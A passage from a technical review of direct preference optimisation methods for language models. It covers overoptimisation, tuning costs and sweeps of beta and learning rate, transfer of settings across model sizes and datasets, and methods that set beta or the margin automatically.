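where a and b are fitted constants. R peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), so if a is twice b, the best KL divergence is e², or about 7.4. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The data therefore support a hump without establishing its exact form.

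Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the cause is the same freedom that permits displacement. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. If all three start out equally probable, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two stay equally probable. A policy can satisfy this by giving each of them half the probability, or by giving nearly all of it to the third response, which nobody has rated. In a toy model of token-by-token generation, all three losses moved probability to unseen sequences at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

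Length is only part of the problem. When Rafailov and colleagues added the length penalty from Park and colleagues to the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may have been worse. The penalty raised win rates at equal length, but under a weak KL constraint the penalised model did worse than the one trained with the standard loss.

Guo and colleagues (2025) support the main finding with a different judge, DeepSeek-V3. They trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic-HH at a β of 0.1 and had the judge score its answers throughout training. Under DPO, the win rate fell substantially and answers grew much longer as training went on. Under PRO, win rate and answer length stayed close to their first measurements, which suggests that anchoring the absolute probabilities, as PRO does, addresses part of the cause.

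Kruzhilov found with SGD that a lower β does not always mean a higher KL divergence, so plotting quality against measured KL is more reliable than plotting it against β. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* compares methods at equal KL divergence for a related reason. In its experiments, TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training, moves further from the starting model than DPO and does worse than the paper's own method at the same divergence. The 86,000-GPU-hour sweep in the next section also records KL divergence and response length.

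β, the learning rate and the number of steps together control overoptimisation. If β is too low for the length of the run, the KL divergence keeps climbing after the win rate has peaked. If it is too high, the KL divergence stays small and the win rate may still be rising when training stops. Neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the policy ranks correctly is a reliable guide, since Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between either of these and the win rate among models of the same size. The developer has to save checkpoints, generate answers from each and have them judged. A sweep that scores only the final checkpoint can reject a low β that would have done well with a quarter of the training.

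## What tuning costs and how far results depend on it

Finding good constants takes several training runs, each followed by a round of judging. Most papers list the values tried, so readers can count the runs and estimate their cost.

### Counting the runs

In *SimPER*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared a loss that has no constants with six that do. They followed the search strategy of Meng and colleagues and tried four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ for every method. Liao and colleagues trained models of similar size with the same batch size and number of epochs. On four A800 GPUs, a run took nearly 8 hours with DPO and 6.2 hours with SimPO. The last column below uses the DPO time for every loss with a reference model and the SimPO time for every loss without one.

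| Method | Values tried in the loss | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPER | none | 4 | 100 |
| DPO | 3 of β | 12 | 380 |
| KTO | 3 of β, both weights fixed at 1 | 12 | 380 |
| CPO | 3 of β, λ fixed at 1 | 12 | 300 |
| IPO | 4 of β | 16 | 510 |
| SimPO | 2 of β, 6 of γ | 48 | 1,190 |
| SLiC | 4 of δ, 4 of λ | 64 | 1,590 |

The full comparison takes 168 runs and about 4,500 GPU-hours for each starting model. The number of runs per method depends on the chosen grid as well as on the loss. KTO has three constants and CPO has two, but each takes only 12 runs because the grid varies only one of them, β. Also testing four values of CPO's other constant, λ, would raise its count to 48 runs.

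Researchers may publish a tuning grid without having run all of it for that paper. Liao and colleagues write that they tuned every competing method extensively, yet their length-controlled win rates for DPO and SimPO on both Mistral models match those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal. These scores probably come from Meng and colleagues' earlier search.

Methods that adjust β or the margin automatically do not always shorten the search. In the grids that Liao and colleagues list, two such methods, α-DPO and β-DPO, each have 24 combinations of constants at every learning rate, while DPO has three.

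Evaluating the models adds to the compute that tuning requires. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) used 8,454 H100 GPU-hours for training and another 3,395 for evaluation, which involved eleven benchmarks, two judges and many intermediate checkpoints.

The compute needed for tuning also rises steeply with model size. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, one preference run took 10 hours on eight H100s (80 GPU-hours) for the 8-billion-parameter model and 19 hours on 64 H100s (1,216 GPU-hours) for the 70-billion-parameter one. Twelve runs on the larger model would take about 14,600 GPU-hours, more than Mahadik and colleagues used for their entire study.

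A method tuned with a larger search can score higher through luck alone. Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.4 points for one of their AlpacaEval 2 results. If chance alone made scores vary by that much and all settings of a method were equally good, the best of four runs would on average exceed the true score by 1.4 points, the best of 12 by 2.3 and the best of 48 by 3.1. SimPO's larger search would give it slightly less than a point over DPO. That is a small part of the lead of at least 3.8 points that Meng and colleagues found, but it is as large as many of the differences that papers report between newer methods.

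### A sweep of 86,000 GPU-hours

Someone who can do only a few tuning runs needs to know how well a method performs at ordinary hyperparameter settings as well as at its best ones. Ahrabian and colleagues (Findings of NAACL, April 2025) compared DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, the length-normalised version of DPO, across whole grids of settings.

The researchers trained Phi-3 Medium, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on a filtered part of SafeRLHF, a preference dataset about safety and helpfulness. They tested on Anthropic-HH because a released model also receives requests that differ from its training data. Every preference run started from the best model found in a grid search for SFT and lasted one or three epochs at a batch size of 256. The sweep repeated the grids below at each learning rate. A small reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the answers. In total, the experiments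 took roughly 86,000 GPU-hours, or two weeks on all 256 A100 GPUs in the researchers' cluster.

| Method | β | γ | Combinations | β on DPO's scale, 100-token response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | – | 5 | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| LN-DPO | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 | – | 6 | 0.01 to 0.035 |
| SimPO | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 24 | 0.01 to 0.025 |

The three methods performed similarly at their best settings. Ahrabian and colleagues report the LN-DPO and SimPO results as percentage changes from DPO, which the next table converts to absolute values.

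| At the best setting | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward-model score | 1.6 | 0.3% higher | 2.7% higher |
| Answers that beat the dataset's chosen response | 77.1% | 77.7% | 79.5% |
| Answers that beat the SFT model's | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |
| Mean length in tokens | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |

They also compared the best models prompt by prompt. Each cell below is the share of prompts on which the row's method beat the column's, and the rest are ties.

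| | Against DPO | Against LN-DPO | Against SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 49.0% | 47.5% |
| LN-DPO | 49.5% | – | 46.4% |
| SimPO | 51.1% | 51.1% | – |

SimPO's small lead in the top results may be partly luck, because its grid had about five times as many combinations as DPO's and so more chances of a high score. Its shorter answers and lower KL divergence are larger effects and harder to attribute to luck.

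The methods differ more when they are not using their best settings. Ahrabian and colleagues repeated the comparison with each method's 75th-percentile setting, which does better than three quarters of the others in its grid. They report that DPO's performance dropped sharply, while the other two methods had no similar drop. DPO's win rate against SimPO fell from 47.5% to 44.3%. If ties stayed as rare as before, SimPO's lead grew from under 4 points to about 10. Both length-normalised methods also had higher average scores than DPO across the full grids.

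This result depends heavily on the ranges in the grids. DPO's values of β span a factor of 50, while LN-DPO's span a factor of 3.5 and SimPO's a factor of 2.5. For a 100-token response, which is near the typical length of the trained models' answers, all the SimPO and LN-DPO values are equivalent to a DPO β between 0.01 and 0.035. Four of DPO's five values are above that range. Ahrabian and colleagues report that DPO scored higher at lower β and that many of its runs failed to improve on the SFT model. A DPO grid from 0.01 to 0.035 might well have looked about as robust as the others, although Ahrabian and colleagues also found that results varied more between runs as β decreased. They widened each range until scores levelled off or became extremely variable, which is a reasonable rule but does not make the ranges equally wide.

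Among the best 10% of settings, DPO drifted less than the other two methods, as measured by KL divergence. Ahrabian and colleagues attribute this to the same failed runs, in which DPO had learnt little. The length advantage shrinks further down the ranking, and in the top 25% of settings LN-DPO produced more very long answers than DPO.

Ahrabian and colleagues recommend starting with SimPO, with β at 1.0 or 1.5 and γ near 1.2. For LN-DPO, most of the best models had a β between 1.0 and 2.0. For DPO, they consider a β of 0.05 the best compromise between score and stability. These findings are based on one starting model and one fairly old reward model, which they kept because newer ones would have made scoring too expensive.

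### What a bad setting costs

Mahadik and colleagues measured how the learning rate and β affect DPO. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on one dataset, then ran DPO on Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the preference data released with the Olmo 3 models. For every model, they tested the same nine combinations of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They also did extra runs, mostly to explore learning rates that looked promising for a particular model size.

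At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart. Elo is a rating scale for pairwise contests, here fitted with the Bradley–Terry model, and a 295-point gap means the better model should win 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate. A bad setting can therefore more than cancel the gain from preference training, and the worst models did end up below the SFT model. Each setting had only one run, so part of the spread is chance, but chance is unlikely to explain much of a gap this wide.

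Liao and colleagues also tested SimPO in the MT-Bench experiment on Mistral described earlier, where DPO did fairly well only at a β of 0.01. They varied β with γ fixed at 1.0, then varied γ with β fixed at 2.0. Both constants affected the score, but γ had the stronger effect. The training curves and the results on held-out preference pairs looked alike across these settings, so neither would have helped to pick the better model. Xiao and colleagues also found that SimPO's MT-Bench score depended strongly on γ, and that the pattern differed between models.

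This disagrees with Ahrabian and colleagues, who saw relatively little variation across β and γ in SimPO. The studies used different models, data and judges. Liao and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues were also proposing methods that avoid tuning, so a baseline that was sensitive to tuning suited their argument. MT-Bench is also poorly suited to measuring this sensitivity. Liao and colleagues note that it barely separates the tuned methods in their main results, probably because it has few questions and grades each answer once.

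### The learning rate usually matters more than β

In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve mathematics problems in four ways and built a dataset of 1,100 to 1,600 preference pairs from each. The chosen response was always a correct solution and the rejected response an incorrect one, so the preferences did not depend on a judge's opinion. They then trained the same model on each dataset with 19 settings across SFT, DPO, ORPO and SimPO, for 76 runs in all.

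The table gives the model's accuracy on GSM8K after DPO training on the most successful dataset tested. To produce that dataset, the model listed several approaches to a problem and then worked through each. The model scored 76.1% before training.

| Learning rate | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 77.5% | 77.7% | 77.3% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 79.2% | 78.6% | 78.2% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 81.2% | – | – |
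| 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 80.5% | – | – |

Raising the learning rate fivefold added 3.7 points, while changing β tenfold changed the result by at most one point. The standard error with 1,319 test problems is about 1.1 points, so the effect of β may be zero. This fits the earlier argument that β hardly matters under Adam while the log-ratio gaps are small. But the table has no larger values of β at the two highest learning rates, where β should begin to matter.

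On the other three datasets, DPO scored between 75.8% and 77.8% at every setting, barely different from the untrained model. Tuning the constants did not make up for pairs from which the model learned little. Dokmeci and colleagues conclude that the choice of data mattered more than the choice of loss.

The reported results are from each run's best epoch out of five, selected by its score on the test problems, which hides some severe failures. With SimPO on pairs from a tree search, accuracy on the harder MATH problems fell from 50.6% after the first epoch to 9.8% after the third. A developer who kept only the final model would have discarded a setting that worked well for one epoch.

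ORPO is the clearest example of why copying a learning rate is risky. When Dokmeci and colleagues used the rate Hong and colleagues had recommended, 8 × 10⁻⁶, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 45.6%, compared with 68.4% at 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 76.9% at 7 × 10⁻⁷. The higher rate may suit ORPO's original use on base models, but Dokmeci and colleagues started from a finished chat model and set λ to 1, several times the usual value.

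The best learning rate can also differ between closely related losses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) covers DPO, SimPO and a normalised variant of each on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The final learning rate for DPO was 1 × 10⁻⁷ on Mistral and 3 × 10⁻⁷ on Llama 3.1 and OLMo. DPO's normalised variant used about three times that rate on each model. A comparison that gives every loss the same learning rate can therefore favour one of them by accident.

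### Whether settings carry over to other models and data

Running the sweep on a small model could save most of the compute needed to tune a large one, but in experiments by Mahadik and colleagues the results carried over only between some sizes. They ranked the nine shared settings by the models' average result on four chat benchmarks. The rankings agreed well between the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, with a correlation of 0.70, and moderately to well among the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.82. Every correlation between the two groups was negative, so settings that did well on a small model tended to do badly on a large one. The learning rate that worked best rose from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and then fell as the models grew.

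Very small models can also be poor proxies because judging models may disagree about which settings work best. Two judging models ranked the settings almost identically when the tuned models had at least 1.7 billion parameters, with correlations of at least 0.90. At 0.6 billion, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the answers were too similar in quality to tell apart.

Changing the preference data mattered at least as much. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine settings with UltraFeedback and kept everything else the same. They use regret to measure how much performance suffers from using the wrong setting, with 0 for the best setting in the grid and 1 for the worst.

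| Qwen3 model | Regret on UltraFeedback with the best setting for Dolci |
|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 0.25 |
| 4B | 0.67 |
| 8B | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best of the nine settings for one dataset was the worst for the other. Some of the best values were at the edge of the grid, so better ones may lie outside it. Two datasets are also too few to show how common such reversals are.

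Published recipes suggest that developers put most of their tuning effort into the learning rate. The Tülu 3 team tried DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO. Only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model overall, so they tuned it further. Choosing an objective before tuning it further saves training runs, but it doesn't show that the other two would have done worse with equal tuning. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the team lowered the learning rate and raised the batch size, as is common in SFT for larger models, and then ran a small search over learning rates.

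*Olmo 3* (2025), on a later family of models from the same institute, describes the same loss with β fixed at 5. The team swept only the learning rate and the number of preference pairs, because performance improved up to a point that depended on the task and then declined. The table lists their final settings and those for Tülu 3. The Tülu 3 settings are taken from *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets that reuses them.

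| Model | β | Learning rate | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 260,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 150,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 5 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 200,000 |

The "Think" models write out long reasoning before they answer. The learning rate hardly changed between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Think models, but it differed by a factor of 12.5 between the two 7-billion-parameter models. The kind of model and data evidently mattered far more here than size did. β stayed at 5 throughout, but this is weaker evidence because the Olmo 3 team did not sweep it and probably took it from Tülu 3.

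*When Data is the Algorithm* also uses a β of 5 for seven of its eight open models, including the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, which it trains at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The exception is the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, with a β of 0.5 and a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Each model keeps the same settings on every dataset. The results of Mahadik and colleagues suggest that this biases the comparison towards whichever dataset happens to suit those settings.

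*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a study of differences in values between people, used a β of 0.05 for DPO on 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, except when training the larger model to favour one particular set of values. In that case the model began to end its answers by counting or repeating itself, and the researchers had to raise β to 0.2. Their learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, 40 times that of Tülu 3 8B, may have contributed to the collapse.

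### Cheaper ways to search

Pan, Shen and colleagues (*Pre-DPO*, 2025) tuned hyperparameters in two stages. They first fixed the learning rate at 6 × 10⁻⁷ and tried seven values of β for DPO, or twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO. They then tried each of the two best settings at four other learning rates. This takes 15 runs for DPO and 20 for SimPO, compared with 35 and 60 for the full grids.

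The first stage may discard a β that would have performed best at a different learning rate. Across four starting models and two methods, seven of the eight final learning rates differed from the 6 × 10⁻⁷ used in the first stage, and six of those were higher. Carrying two settings forward reduces this risk, but only a full grid would show what the search missed. The ranges may also have been too narrow. Four of the eight final learning rates were at the top of the range, and for two of the four models the best β for DPO was 0.005, the lowest value tried.

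Results with Pre-DPO also show that the best β depends strongly on the reference model. In this method, the developer trains a model once, then starts again from the original model with the trained one as the reference. The best β for the second run was between 0.05 and 0.2, up to 40 times the best value for ordinary DPO on the same model and data.

Partial runs may save more. Mahadik and colleagues compared the ranking of settings after about 30% of training with the final ranking over all eleven benchmarks. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.90 for models of up to 8 billion parameters and 0.63 for the 14-billion-parameter model. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the setting that led at this point was also the best at the end, while the setting that was best for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst. A partial run on the larger model was therefore a much better guide than a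 full sweep on the smaller one. The early results came from checkpoints of full-length runs, so short runs with their own complete learning-rate schedules might rank the settings differently.

Choosing settings by validation loss works badly, although it would avoid the need for judging. The setting with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, and for the smallest model it was the worst in the grid. DPO's losses are not comparable across values of β, but this does not fully explain the poor results, because even among runs with the same β, the correlation between a low loss and a good overall result ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

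The outcome of tuning also depends on the choice of benchmark. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the chat benchmarks and 2 × 10⁻⁶ on a set of fixed tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. The ranking of settings was mostly consistent across the four chat benchmarks but hardly consistent at all across the fixed tests. A developer who tunes for chat quality should therefore check separately that skills such as mathematics have not suffered.

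Software that picks each new setting from earlier results helps only when there is enough compute for many runs. Mahadik and colleagues simulated four such methods by interpolating between their recorded runs. With compute for about two full runs, none did detectably better than random choice. With compute for roughly sixteen, conformalised quantile regression (CQR) was the most reliable, but its advantage was at most 0.16 standard deviations in the average benchmark score.

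### Where to spend five or ten runs

None of these studies tested a budget of exactly this size, but together their results support varying the learning rate first. The learning rate had the larger effect in the mathematics sweep and was the setting that differed most between the Olmo 3 models, and a poor value can ruin a run with any loss function. With so few runs, a loss with one constant is also easier to tune than SimPO, whose γ may need several runs of its own.

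β can start near 0.01 for DPO. The usual default of 0.1 is probably too high for chat models, since 0.01 was the best value in the grid at every model size on Dolci and the only good one in the Mistral experiment. For LN-DPO, the equivalent is about 0.01 times the typical response length in tokens. That gives 1 for 100-token responses and 5 for 500-token ones, close to the values that Ahrabian and colleagues and the Tülu 3 team settled on.

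Learning rates of 1 × 10⁻⁷, 3 × 10⁻⁷, 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ cover most of the best values in these studies for training all of a model's weights. Reasoning models may need a lower rate. The fifth run can try a rate near the best of these four, or one beyond the range if the best is at either end. Evaluating several checkpoints from each run also compares different lengths of training without extra runs.

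With ten runs, the next step is to try β at about a third and three times its starting value at the best learning rate, then recheck the neighbouring learning rates if β has changed. Alternatively, the developer can start 16 combinations of learning rate and β, stop them all at 30% of training and finish the best four. This uses as much compute as 7.6 full runs and leaves enough to repeat the best one with a different random seed, which Mahadik and colleagues did not do.

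## Setting β or the margin automatically

A developer who cannot run a sweep can use a rule to adjust β or the margin γ during training. The rule cannot simply minimise the loss, because a larger β always lowers −log σ(βΔ) when a pair's gap Δ is positive. If training adjusted β along with the model's parameters, β would keep growing once the policy ranked most pairs correctly, whether or not the answers had improved. The published methods therefore base the adjustment on another measurement, such as how far the policy has moved the two responses apart. Each method also has its own constants, so it saves tuning only if those are easier to set than the constant it adjusts.

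### One β for each batch

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, trained small Pythia models with DPO on two versions of Anthropic-HH: the original, and one in which a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter model had written the rejected responses, which made the responses in each pair easier to tell apart. On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 42% to 33%. On the easier pairs, a higher β helped. They concluded that β should be low when the two responses are close in quality and high when they are far apart.

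β-DPO applies this idea to each batch. It computes M = β₀Δ for every pair, where β₀ is an ordinary fixed β, and then sets

β = β₀ × (1 + α × (average M in the batch − M₀))

Here M₀ is a running average of M over earlier batches, and the constant α sets how strongly β is adjusted. If β₀ is 0.1, α is 0.6, the batch average is 1.5 and M₀ is 1.0, β becomes 0.13.

β-DPO also filters the batch. It keeps a share ρ of the pairs, 80% by default, and draws them with probabilities that follow a bell curve centred on M₀. A pair two standard deviations from the centre has about 14% of the weight of a pair at the centre. Wu and colleagues regard pairs with very large positive gaps as uninformative and those with very negative gaps as possible labelling errors.

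Because M₀ follows the average gap, β keeps returning to β₀. If M has a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, its average over a batch of 64 has a standard deviation of 0.125, so an α of 0.6 moves β by only about 8% either way. The method therefore cannot correct a badly chosen β₀, which still needs tuning.

On Anthropic-HH, GPT-4 preferred the 2.8-billion-parameter model's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 51.5% of the time after DPO. The changing β alone raised this to 55.2%, filtering alone to 53.4%, and both together to 57.1%. For the smallest model (410 million parameters), filtering helped more than the changing β. The later results on larger models depend on the baseline. For the Mistral-Instruct model, Wu and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 23.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 21.0% for their own DPO run. But Meng and colleagues had reached 26.8% with tuned DPO in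 the same setting.

A separate β for each pair did badly, although it would fit the original argument better. When 40% of the pairs came from the easier dataset, the win rate was 29.2% with ordinary DPO, 34.9% with a β for each batch and 16.8% with a β for each pair. Wu and colleagues found that the per-pair version spread the gaps further apart, which made the outliers more extreme. The published formula may also have contributed. It sets no lower limit on β, so with α at 0.6, any pair whose M is more than 1.67 below M₀ gets a negative β. The loss for that pair then rewards the policy for preferring the rejected response.

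The evidence on sensitivity is mixed. On Anthropic-HH, Wu and colleagues tried α from 0.2 to 2.0 and got the best results between 0.6 and 1.0. They describe the method as insensitive to ρ in the main text, but in the appendix the best ρ is 0.3 for the largest model and 0.5 for the smallest, and they advise tuning it for each application. In the main text, ρ is the share of pairs kept, but in the appendix it seems to be the share removed, so anyone copying a value should check which meaning the code uses.

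### Testing each pair under two nearby values of β

ε-DPO, the method in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, estimates how each pair would look if training had used a slightly different β. Training separate models for this would defeat the purpose, so the method uses a property of DPO's optimum. There, a smaller β has the same effect as moving further from the reference model in the same direction. Let s be the policy's scores for all possible next tokens, before their conversion to probabilities, and s_ref the reference model's. The scores

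(1 + ε)s − εs_ref

then approximate a policy trained with β/(1 + ε), and (1 − ε)s + εs_ref approximates one trained with β/(1 − ε). DPO computes both sets of scores anyway, so the test needs no extra forward pass.

For each pair, the method computes the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses at the lower, current and higher β. If the gap is widest at the lower β and narrowest at the higher one, the method uses the lower β for that pair in that step. If the order is reversed, it uses the higher β. Otherwise, it keeps the current β. The average of the values used in the batch becomes the starting β for the next step.

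A short calculation shows what this test measures. For small ε, the slope of the gap equals

Δ − (K_c − K_r)

where K_c adds up, over the positions in the chosen response, the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions, and K_r does the same for the rejected response. A positive value lowers β. For a pair with Δ at 8, K_c at 12 and K_r at 9, the result is 5, so β goes down. Pairs that the policy already separates well therefore tend to get a lower β, and confusing pairs a higher one.

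This is the opposite of β-DPO, which raises β as the gap grows. The ε-DPO paper confirms the difference on Anthropic-HH and gives examples of why a large gap is a poor sign of data quality. In one, a user asks about the singer Bessie Smith, and a DPO-trained policy separates the two responses by a very wide margin. The label may well be wrong, though, because the chosen response offers little more than links, while the rejected one at least attempts a biography.

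With ε at 0.01, the highest and lowest β in a batch differ by only about 2%, so control of β for individual pairs, which the paper presents as the main advance, can't matter much within a batch. The shared β can drift much further because the changes compound. If every pair lowered β for 100 steps in a row, it would fall by a factor of 2.7. Most of any benefit probably comes from this drift, which amounts to a schedule for β. The paper lacks a useful control, a run in which β follows the same path without any test of the pairs.

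ε-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from DPO's 40.3% to 46.4% on Llama-3-Instruct and from 26.8% to 35.6% on Mistral-Instruct. On Arena-Hard the Mistral model improved by less than a point. The search covered three values of ε and four learning rates, or 12 runs for each model. It also started from a β of 0.01, the best value in the DPO search by Meng and colleagues, so it relied on earlier tuning. Both models did best with ε at 0.01. A larger ε made KL divergence and win rate rise faster during training but lowered scores near the start, perhaps because the early policy is a poor estimate of the optimum that the test assumes.

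### A margin that grows with the gap

AlphaDPO leaves β alone and varies SimPO's margin. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, object that SimPO asks for the same margin on every pair, while DPO takes its margins from a reference model that barely distinguishes chosen from rejected responses. Their loss is

L = −log σ(βd − [γ + αM*])

where d is SimPO's gap in average log-probability. M* is βΔ after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. With γ at 1 and α at 0.1, a pair whose gap is two standard deviations above the mean has a margin of 1.2, and one two standard deviations below has a margin of 0.8. No gradient flows through the margin, so the policy cannot lower the loss by shrinking it.

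Setting α = 0 gives SimPO. The formula does not support the paper's claim that α = 1 is equivalent to DPO. Before the rescaling and length normalisation, the expression inside the sigmoid is βD − γ − αβ(D − D_ref). At α = 1 this equals βD_ref − γ, whereas DPO has βD − βD_ref. Because the policy's own gap D cancels out, a pair would keep the same weight throughout training, however well the policy had learned it. The small values of α used in practice have a milder effect of the same kind, keeping more weight on pairs that the policy has already separated.

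Wu and colleagues justify the rule by relating M to the margin of an earlier method, which is the difference between the KL divergences along the two responses. To do so, they replace an average over possible tokens with the log-ratio of the one response in the data. A KL divergence is never negative, but this log-ratio is negative for any response that has become more probable than it was under the reference model. The approximation can therefore be poor for the responses that training favours.

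AlphaDPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 58.7% in its best setting, but it has all of SimPO's constants plus α and, unlike SimPO, needs a reference model. Liao and colleagues found that a run took about 10 hours, the longest of any method they timed.

### A margin based on mutual information

RMiPO, the method of Liao and colleagues, varies the margin without a reference model. They argue that the policy's log-probabilities are a poor guide to which pairs need a large margin, because a stock reply such as "That's a great question" is fairly probable after almost any prompt. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing a response's probability with and without the prompt:

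PMI(y | x) = log π(y | x) − log π(y)

Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −60 with the prompt and −100 without it, and the rejected response, a stock reply, has −45 and −50. With the prompt, the stock reply's log-probability is higher by 15. But PMI, the log-probability with the prompt minus the log-probability without it, is 40 for the chosen response and 5 for the stock reply, so the difference, Δpmi, is 35. By Bayes' rule, Δpmi is also how much higher the prompt's log-probability is given the chosen response than given the rejected one.

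For each pair in a batch, RMiPO scores both responses with and without the prompt, computes Δpmi and sets the margin to

γ = γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min) × exp(−max(0, Δpmi))

It then applies the SimPO loss with this γ. With γ_min at 0.5 and γ_max at 1.5, a Δpmi of 1 gives a margin of 0.5 + 0.37 = 0.87. The margin is 0.55 at a Δpmi of 3, and 1.5 at zero or below. Pairs that the policy barely separates or ranks in the wrong order therefore keep a large margin and influence training for longer. Liao and colleagues use a β of 2.0, a γ_min of 0.3 and a γ_max of 1.6 throughout.

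The published algorithm computes Δpmi from the probability of the whole response, so differences of tens of units should be common, as in the example above. The exponential would then be close to zero or exactly one for most pairs, so the rule would set the margin at or near one of its two bounds. Yet after training, the margins clustered near 0.4 for Mistral-Instruct and near 1.4 for Llama-3-Instruct, which implies typical Δpmi values of about 2.6 and 0.17. The code may average over tokens, and anyone reimplementing the method should check whether it does.

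Liao and colleagues point out that these two clusters lie close to 0.3 and 1.4, the fixed margins that Meng and colleagues found by grid search. This is the best evidence that the rule finds a suitable margin by itself, though it comes from only two models. The bounds also match the lowest and highest values in the SimPO grid, so they already reflect some of the earlier tuning.

Their ablation on Llama-3-Instruct separates three components: tuning γ, using mutual information and using the exponential. The table gives part of it.

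| Components | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned γ only | 66.1 | 28.0 |
| Mutual information only | 65.9 | 28.3 |
| Tuned γ and mutual information | 68.2 | 29.6 |
| Tuned γ and exponential | 67.6 | 28.9 |
| All three | 69.1 | 30.5 |

The full method scored highest on both tests, but the version without tuned γ scored higher on two others, a set of hard reasoning tasks and a set of graduate-level science questions. The differences on IFEval are only slightly larger than its sampling error, about two points for a test of some 540 prompts. Since mutual information affects the loss only through γ, it is unclear what "mutual information only" means.

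The test of the bounds is more informative. It uses length-controlled win rates.

| γ_min and γ_max | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 38.5% | 50.4% |
| 0.3 and 1.6 | 38.1% | 49.1% |
| 0.5 and 1.4 | 37.4% | 48.3% |
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 36.9% | 47.5% |

Liao and colleagues interpret this as stability. But results on the Llama model vary by 2.9 points, nearly five times RMiPO's lead over SimPER on that model. Wider bounds did better each time, so the best setting may lie outside the range tested.

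The last row uses a nearly fixed margin, so it should behave much like SimPO with γ near 1.1. Yet its scores are 4.8 and 2.8 points above SimPO's 32.1% and 44.7%, which match those from the earlier runs by Meng and colleagues. Switching to the default bounds adds only 1.2 and 1.6 points, about one standard deviation of such a score. Most of RMiPO's lead over SimPO therefore probably comes from another difference between the two sets of runs.

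A run took 6.75 hours, compared with 6.17 for SimPO and nearly 8 for DPO. The policy scores each response a second time without the prompt, which may explain why it took 9% longer than SimPO. Dropping the reference model made it faster than DPO and cut peak memory from 82% to 62% of the GPU.

In their limitations section, Liao and colleagues say that RMiPO removes the manual tuning of task-sensitive constants "rather than reducing the number of tunable parameters". Its loss has three constants, one more than SimPO's. They add that RMiPO works only if β is in a reasonable range, and that a poor β harms it less than it harms methods with a fixed margin. They give no measurements for the second claim, and all their RMiPO runs used the same β.

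### Margins from human ratings of strength

All the methods so far infer from the policy which pairs deserve a different β or margin. Some datasets record this directly. In HelpSteer3, human annotators rated how strongly they preferred one response, from 1 for slightly to 3 for much better. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use this rating, k, as the margin and add a scale q for each prompt:

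L = −log σ((βΔ − k) / q)

The scale q lies between 0.5 and 2 and makes the loss less steep for prompts with uncertain preferences. With β at 0.05, a gap of 30 gives βΔ = 1.5, which is 0.5 short of the margin when k is 2. The value inside the sigmoid is then −1 if q is 0.5 and −0.25 if q is 2. Khorasani and colleagues also tested dividing only βΔ by q, which changes the gap needed to reach the margin. Neither version was consistently better.

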